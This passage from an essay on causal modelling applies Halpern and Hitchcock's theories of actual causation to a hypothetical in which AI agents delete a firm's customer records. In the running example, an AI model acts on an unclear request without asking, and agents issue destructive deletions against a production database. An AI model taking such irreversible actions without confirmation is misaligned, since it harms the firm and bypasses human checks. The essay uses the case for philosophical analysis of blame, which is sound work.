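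Under these assumptions, a single event that is not a cause in one model is not a cause in any conservative extension of it. The step that added A1 shows why, because the second agent's command became a cause only when we supposed that the first agent sent nothing, although its equation makes it send a command. The new rule excludes that supposition as abnormal, so the second agent's command is still not a cause.

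The verdict on several events taken together is slightly less stable. Halpern describes a vote that two optical scanners record. The two scanner readings together are not a cause of the candidate's victory at first, become a cause when he adds one variable, and stop being a cause when he adds another. But he proves that, under the same assumptions, the verdict cannot go from "yes" to "no" and back to "yes".

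Halpern admits that the assumption about new variables is "quite a strong one". It means that what actually happened was normal as far as those variables are concerned. This looks wrong in the story of the rocks. To show that Suzy's throw is a cause on the older definition, we imagine that neither child throws, which would not be abnormal. Halpern defends the assumption by arguing that the variables people leave out of a story usually took their expected values, which is why nobody noticed them.

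That defence is weaker for AI failures, where investigators often add a variable because they have found something unexpected. It would be odd to call it normal for another agent to be deleting customer records at the same moment. The result also favours whichever model came first. If the analysis starts with the second supplier's two-variable model and everyone treats the first agent's command as normal, the second agent stays cleared in every later model, but that verdict depends on the supplier's decision to leave the first agent out.

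### What holds for the modified definition

Under the modified definition, the verdict on a single event cannot alternate as variables are added, even without an assumption about normality. The test holds other variables only at their actual values, so if an event passes in one model, the whole test is a statement about that model's variables. Halpern's result about such statements implies that the event also passes in every conservative extension. A single event that is a cause therefore remains one, so its verdict can change at most once, from "no" to "yes". Halpern's guarantee works in the opposite direction, keeping non-causes as non-causes.

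When several events are judged together, the verdict can change at most twice. Adding a variable may make the group a cause, and the group may stop being one if, after another variable is added, some of the events would have been enough. Those events will still be enough after more variables are added, so the full group cannot become a cause again.

Whether a command is part of a cause can keep changing as we add variables, as the last column of the table shows. When we add A1, the two agents' commands together become a cause. After we add K, the first agent's command is a cause by itself, because removing it while holding the log entry fixed makes the controller refuse. The second agent's command is then superfluous until adding N gives it a new partner. The same thing happens with each further pair of variables. This matters when two agents have each done enough to destroy the data, because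 each supplier's position may then depend on the weaker status of being part of a cause.

Later theories are designed to keep their verdicts stable when the variables change. Gallow's theory in *How to Trace a Causal Process* (2023) traces the processes leading out from a cause and counts whatever lies along them as its effects. Adding variables never requires withdrawing one of its causal claims. *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, also by Gallow, offers a theory whose verdicts, positive and negative, stay the same when any inessential variable is removed, and contrasts it with earlier theories on this point. Under that theory, a party couldn't change the answer by dropping an inessential detail, but the two suppliers could still disagree about whether the record of which command ran first is inessential.

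## How finely should each variable be divided?

After choosing the variables, an investigator must also choose each one's range, the set of values it may take. Most of the variables so far have had only two values, which makes this choice easy to overlook. But an investigator applying Halpern's test for a cause can only try values in the range.

### The reviewer who glanced

Suppose the deployer did install a confirmation gate. The agent's command appears on a reviewer's screen, the reviewer glances at it and approves it, and the firm loses its customer records. A careful reviewer would have seen the name of the live database and rejected the command.

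One investigator gives the review variable V two values, "no look" (the reviewer approves the command unread) and "glance". The deletion goes ahead in both cases, so the equation for the loss is L = A and P, and the glance is not a cause. A second investigator adds the value "careful look", and the equation becomes L = A and P and (V is not "careful look"). Changing V from "glance" to "careful look" now prevents the loss, so the glance is a but-for cause.

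The two investigators agree about everything that happened, but the second also considers what would have happened if the reviewer had looked carefully. The firm can test this by showing the same screen to other reviewers and asking them to read it in full. If the screen identifies the database only by a reference number, they will probably approve the command too. In that case, a careful look would not have saved the data, and adding it to the variable's possible values does not change the verdict.

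Adding values to a variable's range can turn a single event into a cause, but it cannot stop a single event from being one, as long as the outcome and the equations for the old values stay the same. The event still passes the test because the actual values have not changed and the alternative value that made it pass is still in the range. Someone who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to keep ranges narrow. The reviewer, for example, would prefer a form that records only whether anyone looked at the command.

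Groups of events have no such protection, as was also true when variables were added. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a case from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer in which a sergeant and a major both order soldiers to march. The soldiers obey either officer, but they obey the major if the orders conflict. If each officer can only order a march or stay silent, the modified definition makes the two orders together the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock object that these two values cannot represent the rule about conflicting orders, so they add a third value for some other order. The sergeant's order is then no longer part of a cause, and the major's order is a cause by itself because the soldiers would not have marched if the major had ordered something else.

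An AI agent might similarly obey its deployer's standing instructions whenever they conflict with a user's request. Suppose both the deployer and the user have told it to delete the same database. If each could only have given that instruction or said nothing, the two instructions together are the cause. If the deployer could also have told the agent to keep the database, the deployer's instruction is a cause by itself, and the user's is no longer part of the cause.

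### A third candidate

Extra values can also have odd effects even when nobody chose them. Halpern takes an example from Livengood in which 19 people vote, 17 for candidate A, 2 for B and none for C. On the 2005 definition, the two votes for B are causes of A's victory. To see why, suppose eight of A's voters had chosen C. A would still have won, with 9 votes to C's 8 and B's 2. But if one of B's voters had also chosen C, A and C would have tied on 9.

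If only A and B were on the ballot, the votes for B would not be causes, because a voter who left B could only have helped A. Halpern says it is sometimes reasonable for a third option to change this, as when people say that Gore lost the presidency because of Nader. Where this seems unreasonable, he again suggests treating the votes of firm supporters as background, or treating a change in their votes as abnormal.

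The modified definition avoids the problem without either remedy. A wins unless at least eight of A's voters change their votes, and eight switching to B is enough, since B then wins 10 to 9. Any group that includes one of B's voters is therefore larger than necessary, so B's voters are not part of any cause, whether or not C is on the ballot.

### When one value covers two different things

A variable's range of values can also be too coarse. Halpern and Hitchcock say that one variable refines another if it splits some of the other's values into several. A variable with the values "no look", "glance" and "careful look" refines one with the values "not reviewed" and "reviewed", because it splits "reviewed" in two.

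Suppose the reviewer had approved the command without reading it, and the firm's incident form records only whether someone reviewed it. To find out whether the missing review was a cause, we set the variable to "reviewed" and solve the equations. But "reviewed" could mean a glance, which would have let the deletion through, or a careful look, which would have stopped it, so there is no correct equation to solve. An investigator will count the missing review as a cause if they take "reviewed" to mean a careful look, and will clear the reviewer if they take it to mean a glance.

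Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, analyse this fault with a simplified medical example. Total cholesterol combines HDL, which in their example prevents heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. Someone can have a medium total because HDL is low and LDL is high, which gives a 0.8 probability of heart disease, or because HDL is high and LDL is low, which gives 0.1. The average in their imagined population is about 0.48, so bringing a person's total to "medium" could either raise or lower the risk. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. They warn that a randomised trial would still produce a single number, without showing that it depended on which drug or diet the researchers used.

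They would accept the whole range of possible effects, an estimate that assigns probabilities to the underlying variables, or "can't tell" as an answer. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) also uses probabilities. It lets the finer change behind a coarse one depend on the endogenous variables that feed into it, and redraws the background influences at random.

On this approach, if most reviews at this firm were glances, "reviewed" would usually mean a glance. We could then calculate the probability that a review would have saved the data, but we still would not know what a review would have done on the day of the loss.

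Whether a coarse variable is good enough depends on the outcome. In a variant of the cholesterol example, both ways of reaching a medium total give a 0.3 probability of heart disease, so knowing the total is enough to assess that risk. The total is still ambiguous for a disease that depends on HDL alone. Halpern and Hitchcock make a similar point with a homeowner whose front door is stuck. Only a solid push will open it, so "solid push or not" is enough to explain why the door opened. But if any push sets off a burglar alarm, a model that includes the alarm must also distinguish a normal push from no push. Similarly, "reviewed or not" may be enough to explain why the firm's log contains an entry, even though it cannot explain the loss.

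Changing a log entry also may not change the behavior it is meant to record. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, ask whether today's air temperature affects tomorrow's. "Today's temperature" could mean the temperature right around the sensor or the average for the region. The two usually match when nobody intervenes, but heating the air around the sensor would change only the first and have almost no effect on tomorrow's temperature. Similarly, a tick in a box marked "reviewed" may be a good sign that somebody read the command, but requiring staff to tick the box would not make them read it.

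### Red or scarlet?

Philosophers discuss how specific a cause should be under the name of proportionality. In an example from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else pecks at a scarlet triangle. Yablo argues that the triangle's being red has a better claim to be the cause than its being scarlet, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson triangle too. Its being coloured would be too broad a cause, since the pigeon would have ignored a blue triangle.

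James Woodward applies the idea to theories that explain causation through interventions. He argues that a good description of a cause specifies when the effect would have been different and leaves out distinctions that make no difference to the effect. A causal claim can be true without fully meeting this standard.

In a causal model, "scarlet or not" has the same fault as "reviewed or not", because "not scarlet" covers both crimson and blue. A variable that lists every shade avoids this fault, but the triangle's being scarlet then counts as a cause of the peck under Halpern's definition, because a blue triangle would have prevented it. The definition therefore does not require a cause to be proportional to its effect. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss the related questions of whether a push and a hard push are one event or two, and if two, which opened the door. They call these pseudoproblems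 and think it is more useful to build a model that describes the effects of interventions unambiguously.

The wording still matters when people argue about blame. They might say the deletion was caused by "the AI", "this model version" or "this output". We can check each description by asking whether something that fits it would have spared the data, and whether something that doesn't fit it would have destroyed the data anyway.

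| Proposed cause | Fits the description, but the data survive | Does not fit it, but the firm still loses the data |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | An AI model that asks first | A hurried administrator who guesses |
| This model version | None | An earlier version that also acts without asking |
| This output | None | A differently worded command that deletes the same records |
| Acting on the unclear request without asking | None | None |

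Describing the cause as "the AI" is too broad and makes every supplier of AI models look equally involved. "This output" is too narrow, because the loss then looks like a single slip, which favors the developer. "This model version" fits well if earlier versions all asked first, but it is too narrow if they behaved in the same way. The developer can check this by giving the earlier versions the same request. The variable M in the original model is based on the description that fits best here.

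### How finely to describe the harm

The outcome variable also has a range. Suppose that a phone call delayed the user's request by ten minutes, and that the firm lost its records at 14:03. If the outcome is "the firm lost its records", the call is not a cause, because the firm would have lost them anyway. If the outcome also specifies the time, the call is a but-for cause, as is anything else that affected the timing, such as a slow network connection.

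Describing the harm more finely in this way never removes a single event from the list of causes. Any change that would have saved the records would also have prevented their loss at 14:03. A party already on the list can therefore get others added by insisting on detail, but it cannot get itself removed.

Detail about timing is sometimes useful. When two agents race to delete the same records, the first agent's command is a but-for cause of the loss at the millisecond it happened, even without the extra variables that record which command deleted them. But the same level of detail also makes the phone call a cause. A firm might have good reason to ask about the call if it lost its records in its busiest hour, but not if the loss would have been just as harmful at any other time.

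The choice of values for an outcome can also rule out causes. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a man called Jones who dies suddenly just before his eightieth birthday. On a simple but-for test, his birth caused his death. They reply that a coroner's model would have one value for Jones dying then and another for his continuing to live. Both values presuppose that he was born, so the model cannot represent what would have happened if he had not been, and his birth cannot count as a cause in it.

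The variable L works the same way. Both of its values presuppose that the firm had data, so the firm's decision to collect customer records cannot count as a cause of losing them. Excluding that decision seems right when the records were deleted. But if an agent had leaked them, a privacy regulator might ask why the firm was keeping them at all, and would need a third value of L for "there was nothing to leak".

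### From a fine model to a coarse one

Work on causal abstraction gives an exact account of when a coarse model is faithful to a finer one. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, start with a rule that translates each state of the fine model into a state of the coarse one. Take any permitted intervention on the fine model. We can carry it out there and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and carry it out in the coarse model. The coarse model is an abstraction only if both routes always lead to the same state. (Every coarse state must also correspond to at least one fine state.)

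Beckers and Halpern give an example with 99 voters and two advertisements that may influence them. The coarse model replaces the voters with three groups of 33 and records only each group's total and which side won. An intervention on an advertisement translates easily to this model, but Beckers and Halpern exclude interventions on a single voter because fixing one person's vote does not fix the group's total. They also warn against merging variables into a sum if different settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes, as happens with total cholesterol.

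"Reviewed or not" does not faithfully summarize the review, because a glance and a careful look both count as "reviewed" but affect the loss differently. "Careful look or not" is faithful, although it also has only two values. Where the investigator draws the line matters more than how many values there are.

The standard also applies to variables that describe what goes on inside an AI model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses it to determine when a system, such as a neural network, implements a particular computation. "The AI model decided not to ask" would be a sound variable only if every way of changing that decision inside the network had the same effect on what the agent did next.

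In practice the match is rarely perfect. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, regard approximation as the realistic case and give the example of the ideal gas law, which is inaccurate for real gases but extremely useful. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes a way to measure how far a coarse model is from being a valid abstraction. Even "careful look" is approximate, since some careful readers would still have missed the database's name. An engineer designing a gate may accept a small average error, but that average does not show whether this reviewer would have noticed this name.

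### Does the verdict survive?

An abstraction preserves the effects of interventions, but it may not preserve verdicts about actual causes. Beckers and Halpern left that question for later work. In *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025) prove that any cause their method finds in a coarse model is also a cause in the full model, but not the converse. They search the coarse model first because that can be much faster. Their definition is probabilistic and requires a cause to make the effect more likely than it would be without the cause.

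The reverse does not hold, because a coarse model can miss a cause that appears in the full model. In the paper's example, a car tries to climb out of a valley and may fail to reach a flag. In the full model, one combination of position, speed and acceleration is a cause of failure, with a probability of 0.345 compared with 0.15 without it. The coarse model merges that state with two others, and the chance of failure from the merged state could be between 0.2 and 0.9. To be safe, the method compares the lowest probability of failure through the merged state, 0.1, with the highest probability without it, 0.15. Because 0.1 is lower, the merged state does not count as a cause, and neither does any other merged state. The method finds the cause again when it splits the merged state into its three parts.

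Similarly, suppose a coarse model groups the fine variables and is an exact abstraction. If a single coarse variable is a cause under Halpern's modified definition, then at least some of the fine variables in its group, alone or together, are a cause in the fine model. This is because we can carry out the same test there by changing all the variables in the group and holding the corresponding groups at their actual values, and the outcome still disappears. But a cause in the fine model may not be a cause in the coarse one. For example, the three-variable model of Suzy and Billy's rocks is an exact abstraction of the five-variable model, yet Suzy's throw is a cause in the five-variable model and only part of a cause in the three-variable one.

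In the original case, an investigator could merge the production access and the missing gate into one variable, "the deployer's set-up was unsafe", without changing the effect of any intervention on the loss. The set-up would correctly count as a cause in this coarser model, but the investigator could not tell from it whether responsibility lay with the engineer who granted the access, the manager who decided against a gate, or both.

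## Which alternatives to what happened should count?

Two investigators can agree on the variables, their values and the equations but still name different causes, because they disagree about which alternatives to what happened are worth considering. In Hitchcock's example, an assassin has a lethal poison but has a change of heart and leaves it out of the victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, which would have neutralised any poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would deny that the antidote saved the victim.

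Halpern and Hitchcock point out that the simple model of this story has the same equation as the forest fire. The victim survives if the assassin holds back or the bodyguard adds the antidote, just as the forest burns if lightning strikes or the arsonist drops a match. A definition based only on the equations must therefore treat the antidote like the match. Under the earlier definitions, the antidote is a cause by itself. Halpern notes that under the modified definition, it is part of a cause together with the assassin's restraint.

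The same thing can happen with a database. Suppose the deployer had installed a confirmation gate, and on Tuesday the agent asked what the user meant and never issued a deletion. Given the production access, the data survive if the agent issues no deletion or if the gate is in place. Both conditions hold, so the gate is part of a cause of the data's survival, and its supplier could claim credit for every day on which the agent issued no deletion.

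### Ranking the alternatives

*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) treats such cases as a serious defect in the definition and repairs it with a theory of defaults, which are assumptions about what typically happens, such as that people do not put poison in coffee. These assumptions produce the normality ordering that earlier made verdicts more stable when we added variables. The ordering compares worlds, where a world is a complete list of values for the endogenous variables. The test may use the world we reach by changing the candidate cause only if that world is at least as normal as the actual one.

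This rule follows an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who found that people imagining how an event might have been avoided tend to change its exceptional features, not its routine ones. Suppose a man leaves work at 5:30 as usual and gets home ten minutes late because of unusually bad traffic. He would have been on time if traffic had been normal or if he had left at 5:20, but we blame the traffic. Both alternatives would have prevented the delay, and the ordering only determines which of them can support a verdict.

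Halpern and Hitchcock first gave each world a numerical rank, with higher ranks for less normal worlds. Coffee with neither poison nor antidote has rank 0, coffee with one of them has rank 1, and coffee with both has rank 2. The actual world has antidote only, and the world needed for the test has poison only. Both have rank 1, so the test may go ahead, and the ranks do not support Halpern and Hitchcock's conclusion that the antidote is not a cause.

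*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock 2013) avoids the problem by allowing some worlds to be incomparable. The actual world is more normal than the world with poison and no antidote in that nobody poisoned the coffee, but less normal in that people do not usually add antidotes. Neither world is at least as normal as the other, so the test cannot use the poisoned one, and the antidote is no longer part of a cause. The assassin's restraint is no longer part of a cause either, which Halpern and Hitchcock do not find especially counterintuitive.

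They also use the ordering to grade causes. A cause's grade is the normality of the most normal world that shows it to be a cause, and people call the cause with the best grade "the" cause. A match is normally a better cause of a fire than oxygen is, because a world without the match is more normal than a world without oxygen. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the oxygen would be as good a candidate as the match.

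### A hundred doctors

Normality matters a great deal for omissions, because many people fail to prevent any given harm. In an example that Halpern and Hitchcock adapt from the philosopher Ned Hall, Billy is in hospital on Monday with a mild illness. The hospital has 100 doctors and has assigned doctor 1 to treat him, but doctor 1 forgets, and Billy is still ill on Tuesday. Any of the other 99 could have given him his medicine, so all 100 omissions are but-for causes of his still being ill.

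Halpern and Hitchcock rank the possible worlds as follows.

| Rank | What happens | Number of such worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has the job of treating Billy, and nobody treats him | 1 |
| 1 | One doctor has the job and treats him | 100 |
| 2 | One doctor has the job, and nobody treats him | 100 |
| 3 | One doctor has the job, and a different doctor treats him | 9,900 |

What actually happened has rank 2. If doctor 1 had treated Billy, the world would have rank 1. That is more normal than what happened, so doctor 1's omission is a cause. If doctor 2 had treated him instead, while doctor 1 still had the job, the world would have rank 3. That is less normal than what happened, so the test excludes it, and doctor 2's omission is not a cause. The same is true of the other 98 doctors' omissions.

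This result requires keeping the actual assignment. The modified definition ensures this because it holds other variables only at their actual values. The 2005 definition, which Halpern and Hitchcock use here, would also let us suppose that the hospital had assigned the job to doctor 2. The world where doctor 2 is assigned the job and does it has rank 1, so every doctor's omission would again be a cause.

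The ranks have an odd effect if doctor 1 remembers to treat Billy. The actual world then has rank 1, and the world where doctor 1 neglects the job has rank 2, so on the modified definition the treatment is not by itself a cause of Billy's recovery. A confirmation gate would have the same problem. It rightly gets no credit on a day with no deletion to stop, but if gates are normal, it also gets none on the day it stops one. Halpern describes a milder use of the ordering that avoids this by grading causes without excluding any. All 100 omissions would then be causes of Billy's illness, and doctor 1's would be by far the best cause.

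### Who should have prevented the loss?

Philosophers disagree about omissions in general. Suppose that a homeowner is on holiday in hot, dry weather, the neighbour does not water the flowers, and they die. Halpern and Hitchcock show that a different ordering can represent each of four views:

- Helen Beebee and Michael Moore deny that omissions are causes, which amounts to ranking inaction as more normal than action.
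- David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer count the neighbour's omission as a cause. The same reasoning makes every other neighbour's omission a cause too.
- Phil Dowe and Hall give omissions a secondary status. This fits an ordering where watering is normal enough to count, but cool weather would have been more normal still.
- Sarah McGrath makes the answer depend on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers.

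The first view depends on a clear line between acting and not acting, and Halpern and Hitchcock doubt that there always is one. If an action hero survives poison gas by holding her breath, we can say that she did something or that she refrained from breathing. The AI model's conduct in the deleted-database case is ambiguous in the same way, since it acted on an unclear request and also failed to ask about it.

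The ranking of the doctors fits McGrath's view. To apply that view to the database, we can suppose that four parties could each have prevented the loss. All four omissions are then but-for causes, so on McGrath's view the verdict depends on what each party was supposed to do.

| Party | What it did not do | A cause if | Not a cause if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train the AI model to ask | It had promised customers that the model would ask | It sold the model as one that acts without asking |
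| Deployer | Install a gate | Its own security rules required one | No rule or contract required one |
| Cloud host | Delay large deletions by a day | Its contract promised the delay | Its contract left such protection to the customer |
| Regulator | Require gates for agents with production access | A statute told it to make the rule | It had no power to make the rule |

A dispute about duty has now become a dispute about cause. Engineers can test whether a day's delay would have saved the records, and all four parties may accept the answer. But when the cloud host says that it did not cause the loss, it is making a claim about its contract, and a reader who takes this as a claim about its servers will be misled. An inquiry may also count the same duty twice, first in deciding who caused the loss and then in deciding which of the causes to blame.

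Halpern and Hitchcock add that we must be able to identify the norm before we know what caused what. A policy that only administrators may take pens meets this condition, but "don't cause problems" does not. Similarly, a rule that agents must not cause data loss cannot help establish whether an agent caused a particular loss.

### Common but forbidden

Halpern and Hitchcock list four kinds of norm that affect people's judgments about causes, and each has a counterpart for an AI agent.

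| Kind of norm | Example | Question about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | When someone usually leaves work | How often does it ask about an unclear request? |
| Moral | How much care a pregnant woman should take of a fetus | Is it wrong to delete someone's records on a guess? |
| Institutional | Who may take pens from a department office | Does the developer's policy require it to ask? |
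| Proper functioning | How a heart or a spark plug is supposed to work | Is it working as its designers intended? |

These norms can conflict. In the story about the pens, administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but the professors usually take them anyway. A professor and an assistant take the last two, and the receptionist has nothing to write with when an important call comes. If only the policy matters, the professor's act is the better cause, which fits the average ratings people gave in the original experiment. If only frequency matters, the two acts are much closer to equal as causes, because both were routine.

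Suppose that the AI model acts without asking on nine out of ten unclear requests, although its developer's policy requires it to ask every time. By the statistical norm, asking would have been less normal than what happened, so the model's failure to ask is not a cause of the loss. By the institutional norm, asking would have been more normal, so the failure is a cause. If neither norm takes precedence, we cannot rank the two outcomes by normality. The test then cannot use the world where the model asks, so the failure does not count as a cause. The developer can therefore clear the model just by showing that it is unsettled which outcome is more normal.

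Another drawback of the statistical norm is that a fault would stop being a cause once it was common enough. Livengood raised a similar problem, using the example of a homeowner who asked a neighbour known to be unreliable to water the flowers, and asked whether people could escape responsibility by building a reputation for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that the neighbour would be just as much to blame morally, but that people would see the neighbour as less of a cause and assign part of the causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing badly. A deployer that knew how often the model failed to ask would be in the homeowner's position.

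Even the statistical norm depends on a comparison group. Halpern and Hitchcock cite a debate about whether to judge behaviour by what is typical of the individual or of its population. If an AI model rarely asks, not asking may be typical of that model but not of AI models in general.

### What the model holds fixed

The normality ordering ranks the alternatives in a model. In *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, McDonald argues that an earlier choice determines which alternatives exist at all. A modal profile specifies which features of a situation we hold fixed and which could have been different, and the same model can be accurate on one profile and inaccurate on another.

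In McDonald's first example, one switch controls two lamps. Lamp 1 is on when the switch is up, and lamp 2 is on when it is down. There is only enough copper wire to complete one circuit at a time. If we hold the amount of wire fixed, the lamps cannot both be on, so "lamp 1 is on" and "lamp 2 is on" must be two values of a single variable. If we allow that there could have been more wire, both lamps could have been on, so each needs its own variable. The same rules for choosing variables therefore require different models, depending on whether we hold the amount of wire fixed.

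The second example shows that an equation can also depend on the modal profile. Alice, a pigeon that pecks only at scarlet things, lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips, and she pecks at a scarlet one. Suppose a model has two variables, whether the chip is red and whether Alice pecks, and an equation that makes her peck exactly when the chip is red. The equation is true if we hold the factory's output fixed, because any red chip in the yard would be scarlet, but it is false if the chip could have been crimson, because Alice would not have pecked at it. So in this case we must say what the factory could have made as well as choose the variables, although Halpern and Hitchcock hold that the world determines the equations once we have chosen suitable variables.

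In the third example, the Queen asks the Prince to water her plant, but he eats biscuits instead and the plant wilts. The greenhouse is unlocked only from 12:00 to 12:15. Biscuits are available only during the same fifteen minutes, in a tearoom at least twenty minutes away. If we hold the lock and the layout of the palace fixed, the Prince can't do both, so eating the biscuits counts as a cause of the wilting. It doesn't count as a cause if he could have done both. With the same facts held fixed, if the biscuits give him a stomach ache, his failure to water the plant counts as a cause of it.

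Something similar could happen at the firm with the deleted database. Suppose its only engineer spent Monday improving a dashboard and had no time to install a gate. The work on the dashboard is a cause of the loss if we hold the staffing fixed, but not if the firm could have hired a second engineer. A manager who treats the staffing as fixed will conclude that the engineer's choice of task caused the loss, and will not ask about the budget.

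McDonald argues that holding only the laws of physics fixed would make almost everything a direct cause of almost everything that came later. For example, a car was parked near Seattle on 21 May 1932. Under those laws, it could instead have travelled through a wormhole to Wuhan and exploded, killing the first COVID-19 patient before the virus spread. The parked car would therefore count as a direct cause of the pandemic.

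A single model also cannot cover every possibility. McDonald borrows the example of a gas cylinder with a plunger that can be locked in place or left free to move. No single set of equations describes both cases, because the plunger's position determines the volume of the gas when the plunger is locked, but the volume determines the position when the plunger is free.

In *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, McDonald points out that the difficulty of deciding which alternatives count affects any theory that defines actual causation through counterfactuals or general causal laws, not just causal models. McDonald concludes that causation itself is relative to a modal profile.

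### This rather than that

Another approach includes the alternatives in the causal claim. On the contrastive view, which McDonald attributes to Schaffer and Hitchcock, one event causes another only relative to a set of alternatives for each. A full causal claim then has the form "this rather than that caused this rather than that".

This fits the case of the reviewer who glanced at the deletion command. The firm lost its records rather than keeping them because the reviewer glanced at the command rather than looking carefully. Glancing rather than not looking at all did not cause the loss, since the command would have gone through either way. Both claims are true, and the two investigators who disagreed about the glance could each accept the other's claim.

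Someone can use variables with several values without accepting the contrastive view. McDonald explains that a theory can count the glance as a cause, without qualification, as long as some suitable set of alternatives makes it one. On the contrastive view, the comparison is part of the verdict, so a report that later shortens the finding to "the reviewer caused the loss" leaves out part of it.

Besides these contrasts, a modal profile specifies what could have been different in the surrounding situation. The contrast "glancing rather than looking carefully" leaves open whether the reviewer had time to look carefully. If we hold fixed a quota of one approval every five seconds, the reviewer may not have been able to.

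### Can a modeller remove any cause?

Halpern and Hitchcock concede that a modeller who is free to choose the normality ordering could reject any causal claim by ranking what actually happened as more normal than every alternative that would support the claim. A deployer could produce a model in which the loss has no cause by describing Tuesday as an ordinary day: users often write vague requests, the AI model usually acts on them, every agent has production access, and no firm in the industry uses gates.

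Halpern and Hitchcock reply that people can defend and criticise an ordering on rational grounds. Psychologists have identified many of the norms that people use, and the law supplies others. For example, a seat belt weaker than the legal standard can be a cause of a death, but if the belt meets the standard and breaks under extreme force, the circumstances of the accident get the blame. They do not expect such considerations to leave only one acceptable ordering, and they accept that actual causation becomes partly subjective and value-laden, though the equations remain objective.

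This reply is strong when there is a written standard or a settled practice. It is weaker for AI agents, because firms have had little time to agree on what a careful deployer does. The freedom is also one-sided, because the ordering can rule out a single event that passes the plain test but can never turn one that fails it into a cause. The freedom therefore tends to help whoever is trying to shorten the list of causes.

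Lewis would have objected to shortening the list in this way. He called singling out some causes and demoting the rest "invidious discrimination", and he left it out of his theory. Halpern and Hitchcock agree with him that there is an objective structure and that practical interests affect which causes people mention. They disagree with him only about whether those interests belong in the definition of a cause. If the cloud host had no duty to delay deletions, Lewis would still count its failure to delay them as a cause, though one that nobody need mention, while Halpern and Hitchcock would not count it as a cause.

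### Better variables instead of norms

Thomas Blanchard and Schaffer argue that we do not need normality to determine causes if we choose better variables. In the bodyguard's case, we can add a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison. The victim then survives if there is no poison or if the antidote neutralises it. Nothing was neutralised, and on the modified definition the antidote is no longer part of a cause. The assassin's restraint is now a cause by itself, whereas the normality ordering excluded it. For the gate, the corresponding variable is whether it blocked a command, which we could check in a log.

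Halpern agrees that this is arguably the better solution for the bodyguard example, but he does not accept the general claim. Normality also helps with the voting examples and makes it possible to grade causes, and people seem to take it into account. He adds that nobody has proved that extra variables can always replace normality, and that there may be cases where no number of them would be enough.

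Omissions are a hard test for Blanchard and Schaffer's approach. If a gardener fails to water the Queen's plants, the Queen has also failed to water them, and either could have saved them. Blanchard and Schaffer exclude the Queen by requiring a model to represent only possibilities that "we are willing to take seriously". McDonald suggests that we don't take the Queen watering the plants seriously because it would be very unlikely or unusual. If so, normality still affects the verdict through the choice of variables. An investigator who leaves the cloud host out of the model because hosts never delay deletions makes the same judgment as one who includes the delay and ranks it as abnormal, but only the second records that judgment where the customer can challenge it.

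## Is there a cause that does not depend on the model?

If a different choice of variables can change the verdict, there may be no single fact about what caused the loss, or there may be one that some causal models misrepresent. When two investigators reach different verdicts on the same incident because they used different models, one of them must be mistaken only if there is such a fact.

### Objective equations, subjective verdicts

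Halpern and Hitchcock hold that judgments of actual causation are partly subjective because people choose the variables. They say most philosophers have instead treated causation as having a structure to be analysed, like a molecule. They reply that actual causation is only one part of causation. Because the equations are objective, causation can be largely objective even if verdicts about Tuesday's loss are not.

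On this view, people can still criticise each other's models. A lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused an accident must be able to justify the model, and the opposing lawyer needs to know which objections are legitimate. One legitimate objection is that an equation gets the effect of an intervention wrong, for instance because the car would have crashed even with good brakes. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), which uses Halpern and Pearl's definition, calls for a clear rationale for every causal model and, ideally, peer review.

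Halpern and Hitchcock also let an investigator who is unsure which equations are true assign probabilities to several causal models, and then speak of the probability that one event caused another. But this helps only with uncertainty about the equations, and a developer and a deployer may agree on every equation and still disagree about what to put in the background.

Rosenberg and Glymour, in *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's book of the same name, point out that in engineering there is often a fact about what caused a failure. When a machine of known design gives the wrong output, certain components have failed, and replacing them will fix the machine. Halpern and Hitchcock could reply that the variables already come from the known design, and that the intended output already determines what counts as a failure. A firm that connects an AI agent to its database may have no design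 document listing a confirmation gate as a component, so it can't look up whether one is missing.

Rosenberg and Glymour also describe a gang leader who orders an obedient gang to join in a murder. They all shoot at once, and any one bullet would have killed the victim. Under the modified definition, only the leader is a cause, because nobody would have fired without the order, but the victim would still have died if any one follower had not fired. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result morally intolerable.

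The same thing happens if one AI agent orders a second to join it in deleting the customer records and the second always obeys. Then A2 = A1 and L = A1 or A2, and the first agent's delete command is the only cause. If the modeller adds the variables used earlier for simultaneous deletions, which record whether the deletion happens through the first agent alone, the second alone, or both, the second agent's delete command is a cause too. But someone who adds those variables only after seeing an unwelcome verdict is choosing the model to get a different verdict.

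Philosophers also disagree about what makes the equations correct. Most think that a model is correct if certain counterfactuals are true. Gallow's *A Theory of Structural Determination* argues that, on this view, it is hard to ensure that one dependence in the model could change without disturbing the others, and offers an account that guarantees it. The dispute probably matters little in the case of the deleted database, because engineers would run the same tests on either account.

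### Hall's gerrymandered variable

Ned Hall thinks that some verdicts are wrong even if we add "in this model". Halpern gives a simplified version of Hall's example, which we can adapt to two agents. The first agent's command (A) deletes the customer records, and the second agent's command (D) deletes an old archive. Let B stand for the loss of the records and E for the loss of the archive. Then B = A and E = D, and all four variables are 1. The second agent's command plainly has nothing to do with the customer records.

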